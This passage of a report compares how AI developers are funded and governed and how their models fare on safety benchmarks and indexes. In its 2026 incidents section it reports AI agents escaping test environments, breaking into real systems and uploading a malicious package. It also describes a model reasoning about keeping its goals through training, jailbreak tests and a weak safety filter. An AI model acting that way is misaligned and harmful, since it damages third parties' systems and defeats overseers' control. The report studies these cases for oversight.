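Sarvam needs paying customers, and Zhipu relied mainly on investors' money until its coding tools began to sell. Other company-led developers have had different sources of money, which affects what their researchers can work on. OpenAI started as a charity, Anthropic now earns nearly enough from customers to cover its costs, and DeepSeek relied on a trading firm's profits for about three years.

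### Why OpenAI stopped relying on gifts

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges. They planned to make its findings public and free to use, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026). By OpenAI's own later count, donors gave only about $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk.

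Meanwhile, the cost of frontier research was rising fast. OpenAI's researchers calculated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Cheaper chips offset only a little of that growth. No charity can expect its donors to give ten times as much every year, and the founders had already concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars annually. The nonprofit spent $51 million in total in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. All the cash the nonprofit ever received from donors would have covered about ten days of that spending.

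Musk agreed that donations would not be enough and suggested in early 2018 that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company. The other founders refused and Musk left the board, but both sides expected a business to fund the research.

Their judgement still looks right. Gifts and grants can pay for a model like Olmo or Apertus, but nobody has yet offered a charity billions of dollars a year to train models. The chairman of Ai2 gave much the same reason in 2026 for his institute's difficulty in keeping up. IIT Bombay puts BharatGen's public support at about $150 million in total.

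### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, saying it needed to raise money for computing and for hiring and keeping good people. Investors and staff could share in the profits up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had put in more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

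Later investors wanted the limit removed. Mint reports that a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would have turned into debt if OpenAI had not changed its structure. In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Such a company has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must also consider a stated public purpose, and they largely decide how to weigh that purpose against the shareholders' interests.

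The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on everything above the limits for 26% of the company and rights to more shares. The exchange leaves it better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, because the old claim might never have paid anything. But it leaves the foundation much worse off if OpenAI captures a large part of the world's income, which is the outcome the limits were designed for.

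The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away $41 million that year and has promised at least $1 billion for 2026. At the $14 million per run estimated earlier, $1 billion would pay for about 70 training runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists the Foundation's priorities as health, jobs, community programmes and protection against AI's harms, so universities that want to train large models will probably get little of the money.

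OpenAI now gets its money from investors and customers. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI was telling investors its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not on course to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and Jared Kaplan, a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University. They started the company in 2021. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, but no charity has ever controlled it.

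Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that give their holders none of the profits.

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees may not have a financial interest in the company.
- A company owned by the seven founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

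Four founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the vote. If no majority agrees, the founders' votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' vote, and that each founder can give away 98% of their stock without losing a say. The arrangement ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

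Anthropic's founders gained extra votes with the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they had none before. Anthropic justifies the change by saying it needs to concentrate control and capital to reduce AI's risks. To accept this, the public has to trust seven people's judgement for a long time.

The trust has the right to pick most directors, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management and can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the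 Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty.

### Anthropic's revenue and its chips

| Billion dollars | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | 8.06 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 | 0.69 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | About 10 | 0.57 |

The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from Anthropic's filing, and those for the third quarter come from an amended version. Compute made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, based on the numbers in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), less than the 70% Epoch AI had calculated from press reports.

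Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this figure is a poor measure of its spending. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) attributes most of the loss to an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. A similar charge inflated Zhipu's 2025 loss.

Customers now pay for most of Anthropic's research. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after partner fees, marketing and the cost of running Claude for customers. That left $10.8 billion. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, and its salaries and other costs were slightly more than the remainder. By the end of June, investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic since its founding, and it still had about $132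 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic raised so much because it has promised to buy far more computing than it uses today. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its commitments at $900.9 billion. About half is due by the end of 2030, which comes to over $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The listing and a private sale of shares in November brought in more than $107 billion, including about $2 billion that went to the founders, but that covers only about a year of the commitments.

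### Does safety research need a frontier company?

Anthropic explained in a 2023 essay why it builds frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, so researchers who study weaker ones could miss it. Some safety methods, such as having a model criticise and correct its own answers against written principles, also work only with a capable model. Researchers also need to test whether a method that works on today's model still works on a larger one. Since large models are expensive, a safety laboratory needs either a very rich donor or income from sales.

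According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that building safe AI leads to commercial success because businesses want models they can understand and control.

The first part of this argument is persuasive, but it supports giving researchers access to frontier models more than it supports owning a company. An outside researcher with the weights of a strong model can do many of the same experiments, as Apollo Research did with GLM-5.3. However, outsiders need the developer's permission to study the strongest unreleased models, and few can afford to train such a model differently from the start to see the effect. A government could require developers to give outsiders access, but it could not easily fund repeated frontier training runs for them.

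Amodei's second argument applies to only some kinds of safety. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't delete its records. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Customers may even dislike that safeguard if it blocks their legitimate requests.

Sales can also shape what a company builds. Anthropic's early decision to train its models for coding steadily brought in business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Zhipu's revenue has since shifted toward coding too. A university group might also have chosen coding, but it could have dropped it without losing its income.

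Anthropic's compute spending suggests that serving customers hasn't crowded out research. Serving customers took at most 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. Anthropic says demand exceeded the compute it had, so it could presumably have earned more by giving its researchers less compute. But "research" includes training the next product, and these figures don't separate out safety work.

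The consultancy Forrester predicts in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that the listing will force Anthropic to choose between its research plans and results for shareholders. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell, which would hurt employees who hold shares. Anthropic's computing contracts look like a stronger pressure, because many require payment whether or not it uses the chips, and neither the trust nor the founders can vote to cancel them.

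Mowshowitz objects to the plan itself. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Many people in AI safety regard having AI improve AI as one of the most dangerous things a developer could do. Anthropic may still reduce the danger if its founders are right that a rival would do it anyway, and less carefully, but no one can tell from its financial accounts whether they are right.

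Enforcing its rules also costs Anthropic money. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other developers who train their models on Claude's answers. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company has been trying to limit this copying. It seems willing to give up some sales to do so, though it also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from catching up.

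### DeepSeek's trading firm

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, so it had no outside investors to satisfy. High-Flyer already owned about 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, which it had bought before the United States restricted their export to China. DeepSeek therefore began with a computing cluster that few universities could match.

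Liang used this freedom to run DeepSeek rather like a university laboratory. He told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that researchers could pursue their own ideas and use the training chips without asking for approval. Aghion and colleagues thought companies would allow this only while they were far from having a product. DeepSeek did so while already selling access to its models, probably because it didn't depend on the sales.

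In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of that himself. The other investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages. They got no votes and can't sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The exception was a state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly and can vote. These terms come from press reports, and DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about them.

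DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. State investors provided 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to Caijing, which cites The Information. DeepSeek doubled the round partway through because NVIDIA's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that company records list China Mobile, China Telecom and Tencent among the investors.

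Liang told investors before the first round that he puts basic research ahead of short-term profit and will keep releasing open models. They face a five-year lock-up and have almost no votes, so they have little power to change this. But High-Flyer's profits alone could no longer cover the cost of staying near the frontier, or at least Liang chose not to rely on them. OpenAI's founders had concluded nine years earlier that donations alone would not cover their costs.

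### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 partly because its V3 model seemed to have cost only $5.6 million. V3's technical report bases that figure on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
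| Learning to handle long texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek's total is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb used earlier gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is about half as many as Apertus required, and DeepSeek reports using a little under half as many GPU-hours as Apertus did.

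But the figure covers only the final run. The team said in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries, and it includes the chips at an hourly rental price instead of their purchase price. Buying the 2,048 chips used in the run would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the reported figure, at the $30,000 per H100 implied by the prices of Khandelwal and colleagues.

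DeepSeek's experiments probably also cost more than its final training run. If the final run was 18% of the compute bill, as Ai2 estimates for some of its own work, the full bill was about $31 million. If it was 10%, as at OpenAI in 2024, the full bill was $56 million. Both totals are small by the standards of American companies, so DeepSeek was efficient, though much less so than the headlines implied.

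In a 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1. That covered only the extra training that turned V3's pre-trained model into a reasoning model. A team starting from scratch would also have to pay for the pre-training.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their degrees and people a few years out of university. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, examines where DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked. Zegart and Johnston found career records for 201 of the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 111 (55%) had only had Chinese affiliations, and 49 (about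 a quarter) had spent time at an American institution.

Zegart and Johnston treat this as a warning to the United States, which has long assumed that the best researchers will come to it. The study is good evidence that a company can reach the frontier with mostly home-trained staff. It can't show that DeepSeek succeeded because of them, since it doesn't compare the company with less successful Chinese laboratories. An author list also leaves out staff who don't publish, and publication records can miss a degree or a short stay abroad.

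Universities paid to train these researchers, so DeepSeek relies on academia even though it is company-led. The $5.6 million also excludes that cost.

### Who can stop a project

The chief executive of each company can stop a training run, and Anthropic told investors that it had delayed one over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The situation is harder when a chief executive wants to continue a run that others think is too dangerous.

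The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) notes that Microsoft, which owns 27% of the company, can do neither. Under terms agreed with Delaware, the Foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release. The committee's chair in October 2025 was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. That overlap weakens the check, because the other Foundation directors would largely be overruling decisions they had made as company directors.

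OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its researchers, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price.

Anthropic's trust could face the same problem. To remove Amodei, it would have to persuade the directors it elected to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. His fellow founders control half the votes and the staff hold valuable shares, so a trust that acted against their wishes would struggle even before anyone tried to change its powers.

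DeepSeek has no known equivalent of either body. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang's own investment kept him in control. The state fund has voting rights but holds only a small stake. Whatever its shareholding, the Chinese government could stop a project through regulation or pressure, although it might do so for reasons other than safety.

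### What they publish and how they pay

DeepSeek publishes the most, including its models' weights, detailed technical reports and some of its training software, but not its training data. OpenAI has moved furthest from its original plan. In 2023 it withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety, but in 2025 it released the weights of its GPT-OSS models. Anthropic publishes extensive safety research and long reports on its models' behaviour, but does not release Claude's weights.

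Funding partly explains why these companies differ in how much they release. Anthropic and OpenAI need the income from their best models, while DeepSeek's owner could afford to give its methods away. Liang has also argued that publishing earns respect and attracts good researchers. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish. But Zhipu also releases its model weights while depending on investors and customers, so having a rich backer isn't the only reason a company might release them.

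The American companies keep staff mainly by giving them shares. OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and its listing made thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. Some employees may be more likely to leave once they can sell their shares, since they no longer need to stay until a listing. DeepSeek had no outside price for its shares until June 2026, so it had to attract staff with salaries, chips and interesting work. After two funding rounds, it can also offer shares with a known value.

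## Which models are safer

Companies can pay for safety teams and outside testers that few universities could afford, but their models aren't necessarily safer. "Safer" can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, that its developer tests and contains it well, or that it is too weak to do much harm. Developers rank differently on each measure, and universities do best on the third because their models are generally weaker.

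### Refusing harmful requests

In December 2024 MLCommons, a nonprofit with both companies and academics on its board, released a hazard benchmark called AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Testers send a chatbot prompts in 12 categories, from violent crime ("How do I make a bomb?") to defamation and unqualified medical advice. Developers can practise on some of the prompts, but MLCommons keeps others hidden so that nobody can train a model on them. Specially trained language models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small share of the answers.

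MLCommons grades each chatbot against a reference system that combines the two best-performing small open-weight models. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad answers as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference gave bad answers to 2% of prompts, a Good chatbot would do so for 1% to 3% and a Poor one for more than 6%.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, 14 of them from companies. The other, Ai2's Olmo 7B, was the only one graded Poor. Google's Gemma 2 9B is only slightly larger and also has open weights, but it was graded Very Good, so neither size nor openness explains Olmo's grade. Filters explain some of the differences, since two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when extra software screened their answers. The Olmo entry lists no such filter.

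Ai2 did have a filter, WildGuard, and outsiders looked for flaws in Olmo with it attached at a public event in 2024. *To Err is AI* (2024), a report on the event, explains that WildGuard responded to a bad answer by prompting Olmo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than simply blocking the answer. This made the system easier to trick than the organisers had expected. They discovered the setting while reviewing participants' reports.

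Ai2's later models did better. Stanford HAI publishes results from HELM Safety, which averages five tests of social bias, responses to harmful requests and needless refusals into a score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 13B (November 2024) | Ai2 | 0.77 |
| Olmo 2 32B (March 2025) | Ai2 | 0.90 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | DeepSeek | 0.89 |
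| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.98 |

The larger Olmo matched Zhipu's model and beat xAI's, though xAI had far more money. OpenAI still scored higher, but Stanford HAI warns that the best models' scores are now so close that the tests may not meaningfully distinguish them.

A comparison of small models includes a university's. Wizwand's *Safety on Safety Evaluation Suite*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives these scores, which appear to come from Ai2's Olmo 3 report:

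| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | Ai2 | 91.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | 87.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alibaba | 78.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | 74.3% |
| Apertus 8B | EPFL and ETH Zurich | 71.1% |

Ai2, the nonprofit institute, ranks first on refusals and the Swiss universities rank last, with the companies in between. Post-training is a more likely cause of these differences than the type of institution, because developers teach models to refuse during that stage. If the type of institution determined how often a model refuses, Ai2 and the Swiss team should be closer together.

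Ai2 isn't a neutral judge, however. The Olmo 3 report uses WildGuard to grade many of the answers, and Olmo may have learned the kind of refusal that WildGuard recognises. Ai2 does include XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. AILuminate has no such check. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, its grades don't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything could score very well.

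Training for skill may also make a model less cautious. Olmo 3 7B scored 89.9% before reinforcement learning and 87.6% after it. The drop is small, but *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers only company models, similarly reports that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

### When users push harder

Most of these tests use fairly direct requests. MLCommons later tested 39 models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and found that none of the models did as well under attack as in normal use. It replaced the models' names with numbers, so readers can't tell from the results whether company or university models resist attacks better.

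The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Zhipu's earlier model had scored 0.90 on HELM Safety, but that suite mostly contains obviously harmful requests, whereas a specialist's question about a virus or a software flaw can look like ordinary work.

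Refusing questions is also different from behaving well during a long task. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in safety between leading models working as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Many of those open-weight models come from companies, so this is evidence about openness more than about academia.

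### Testing and containment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what developers do as well as how their models behave. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are some of the grades:

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
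|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms, a category that relies heavily on safety benchmarks, but did worse on assessing risks before release. A company can therefore have a fairly well-behaved model but little process for checking whether that model is dangerous.

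The companies' survey answers show how different those processes are. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that American and British government institutes and several independent laboratories had tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous skills or deception. Some testers spent more than two weeks with a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. The outside tests finished only after many of OpenAI's own teams had started using the model. Z.ai commissioned no outside tests before release and had published no safety framework, although it said it had rehearsed its response to an emergency. It reported a safety team of ten or more technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight areas of safety research but gave no staff numbers.

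Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit, since a company that gives its models away can't monitor every user. But it could still test them before release.

Six of the seven experts work at universities, but they graded no university or nonprofit institute. An academic project would probably get low grades. For example, the manual checks and outside trials of Apertus covered far less than the tests of GPT-5.5. But a formal plan for catastrophic risks would matter less for Apertus than for Claude, because Apertus is much less capable.

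Academic developers could copy a test that OpenAI ran before releasing the weights of GPT-OSS. OpenAI trained the model on biology and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous other people could make it. This takes far less computing power than pre-training, and it matters most for models that anyone can modify.

### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

The companies with the best grades also had serious accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt to hide any of this, but called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted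 evidence that the systems were real.

OpenAI had a similar failure that summer, when its agents escaped from a test environment called ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September one of its research models gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in November that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

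On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research runs continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The pauses had substance because both companies gave up valuable computing time, but each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the largest developers had already weakened key safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI were among four companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. OpenAI then paused on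 its own anyway, so the written pledges were a poor guide to its actions.

An academic developer might not have noticed a similar break-in. OpenAI uses a strong model to read the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents and flag anything suspicious. A university supercomputing centre watches for broken hardware and intruders, and has little reason to monitor what a model is doing. When the Apertus team's image downloads reached blacklisted sites, internet providers reacted first. That problem was much milder than a break-in, but it suggests that outsiders might also be the first to notice something worse.

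Universities may be better at reporting a problem than at detecting one. The Apertus team described the blacklist problem in its own technical report, and researchers can earn credit for a paper about an unexpected behaviour. But a university has a reputation to protect, and its lawyers might object to publishing details of a break-in. There seems to be no public case of an academic model attacking a real system, so nobody knows how a university would respond.

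Developers outside companies also take this risk. Ai2 trained its browser agent, MolmoWeb 2, on live websites while OpenAI was cutting its frontier training off from the internet. The agent is much weaker than Claude Mythos 5, but its mistakes on real websites can still affect people.

### Too weak to do much harm

The danger of a harmful answer depends on how much the answer adds to what a person could already find or do. If a weak model answers a request for help with a cyberattack, the code it produces may not work. So university models that refuse less often than Claude can still be less dangerous.

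Companies' open models no longer have much of this protection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier.

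The gap can be wider on the hardest tasks. American and British testers gave Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

No one seems to have published hacking tests of Apertus or Olmo. Apertus 1.5 can't reason and use outside tools in the same answer, which a long attack would probably require. K2 Think V2 reasons much better, so it would be the more useful academic model to test.

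A model's limited capability gives little protection against ordinary harms. A weak chatbot can still write abuse, encourage someone to hurt themselves or give wrong medical advice, and it may make such medical mistakes more often than a stronger one. What protection there is also disappears if the project succeeds in building a more capable model. A university model as capable as GLM-5.2 would need much of the testing that the Future of Life Institute found missing at Z.ai.

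### Outside scrutiny and permanent release

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without asking its developer. They can run it thousands of times, read its full reasoning, change its parameters and measure what happens inside it. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The reasoning seemed aimed at protecting goals the model attributed to its developers. Apollo warned that similar reasoning could lead a model to preserve bad goals.

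Outsiders who test a closed model before release work on the company's terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it lets testers see a model's reasoning if they need to. But testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and the company has the final say on what appears in its own safety reports.

Researchers can't search GLM-5.3's training data for the source of its reasoning about future models, because Z.ai hasn't published the data. With a fully open model such as Olmo or Apertus, they could look for texts that might have caused such reasoning, check when in training it appeared, and retrain a small version of the model without those texts.

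The same openness prevents a developer from correcting a mistake. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic could comply because it controlled the servers the model ran on. A similar order against GLM-5.2 would have left every downloaded copy working. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

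Z.ai has taken this risk into account at least once, when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first limited access to selected security partners. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known software flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

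Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's escaped agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics within a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. This objection is strong for models with the most advanced hacking abilities but much weaker for Apertus, which would give an attacker little that better open models don't already offer.

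### What each sector studies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 paper by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, compared safety research from five leading companies and six American universities. It examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, out of 9,439 on generative AI. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The paper also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

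Companies hold the records of how people use their chatbots, which makes it hard for universities to fill those gaps, even though universities don't depend on selling the product. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers access to the records. Their study counts only published papers, so it may miss research on bias or addiction that companies keep private. Still, it suggests that universities could add more by studying AI in use than by repeating the companies' tests with less computing power.

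### How the law treats universities

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. The exemption wouldn't cover Ai2, which awards no degrees, or a spinout such as Zhipu. California's SB 53 relies mainly on size. It places the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, on developers that exceed its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers above the threshold with less revenue must still publish basic information about a model and report serious incidents. Amendments agreed with New York's governor brought the RAISE Act's size test close to California's.

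Very few academic projects could reach the threshold. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, a run of that size would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.43 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million GPU-hours, or about $228 million

The compute limit in SB 53 is 15 times what was used to train Apertus, and a training run that size would occupy the entire Alps supercomputer for about nine months. A university is more likely to reach the limit by accident, because SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training as well as for later changes. On one reading, a group that slightly modified a very large company model would count as having trained a frontier model itself.

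The EU AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. That exemption wouldn't cover Apertus, which anyone can download and use commercially. Developers of open-source models are excused from some of the Act's paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Training Apertus took about two-thirds of the compute at which the Act's stricter "systemic risk" rules normally begin. A somewhat larger successor could reach that threshold, and the Act has no general exemption from those rules for universities.

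American federal rules may soon change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let a regulator evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. The White House has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Exempting universities is reasonable while their models are weak, since a small team would spend much of its time on paperwork that protects few people. The exemption would be harder to defend for a frontier model, because the danger from a stolen or badly tested model doesn't depend on who trained it. Limits based on capability would work better than exemptions based on the type of institution, though they are harder to write into law.

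### Size, budget, exposure and disclosure

None of this evidence isolates the effect of being a university or a company. The refusal scores come closest because some of the models are similar in size, but their developers' budgets still differ. Alibaba can spend far more than the Swiss universities on examples of good refusals, yet its model scored below Ai2's. Budget probably matters more for outside tests and round-the-clock monitoring, which need staff for as long as the model is in use.

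Popular models also have more recorded incidents. Stanford HAI counts 362 cases in the AI Incident Database in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but the database's editors rely on reports that favour English-language media and prominent cases. A chatbot with a few thousand Swiss users could misbehave more often than ChatGPT and never appear in the database. Companies also give their strongest agents more dangerous tests, which makes accidents more likely.

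Disclosure affects the results too. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a company's score. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Disclosing incidents, however, can make a developer look less safe, since one that kept quiet about a break-in would have a cleaner public record than Anthropic.

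## Which models are more useful, and to whom

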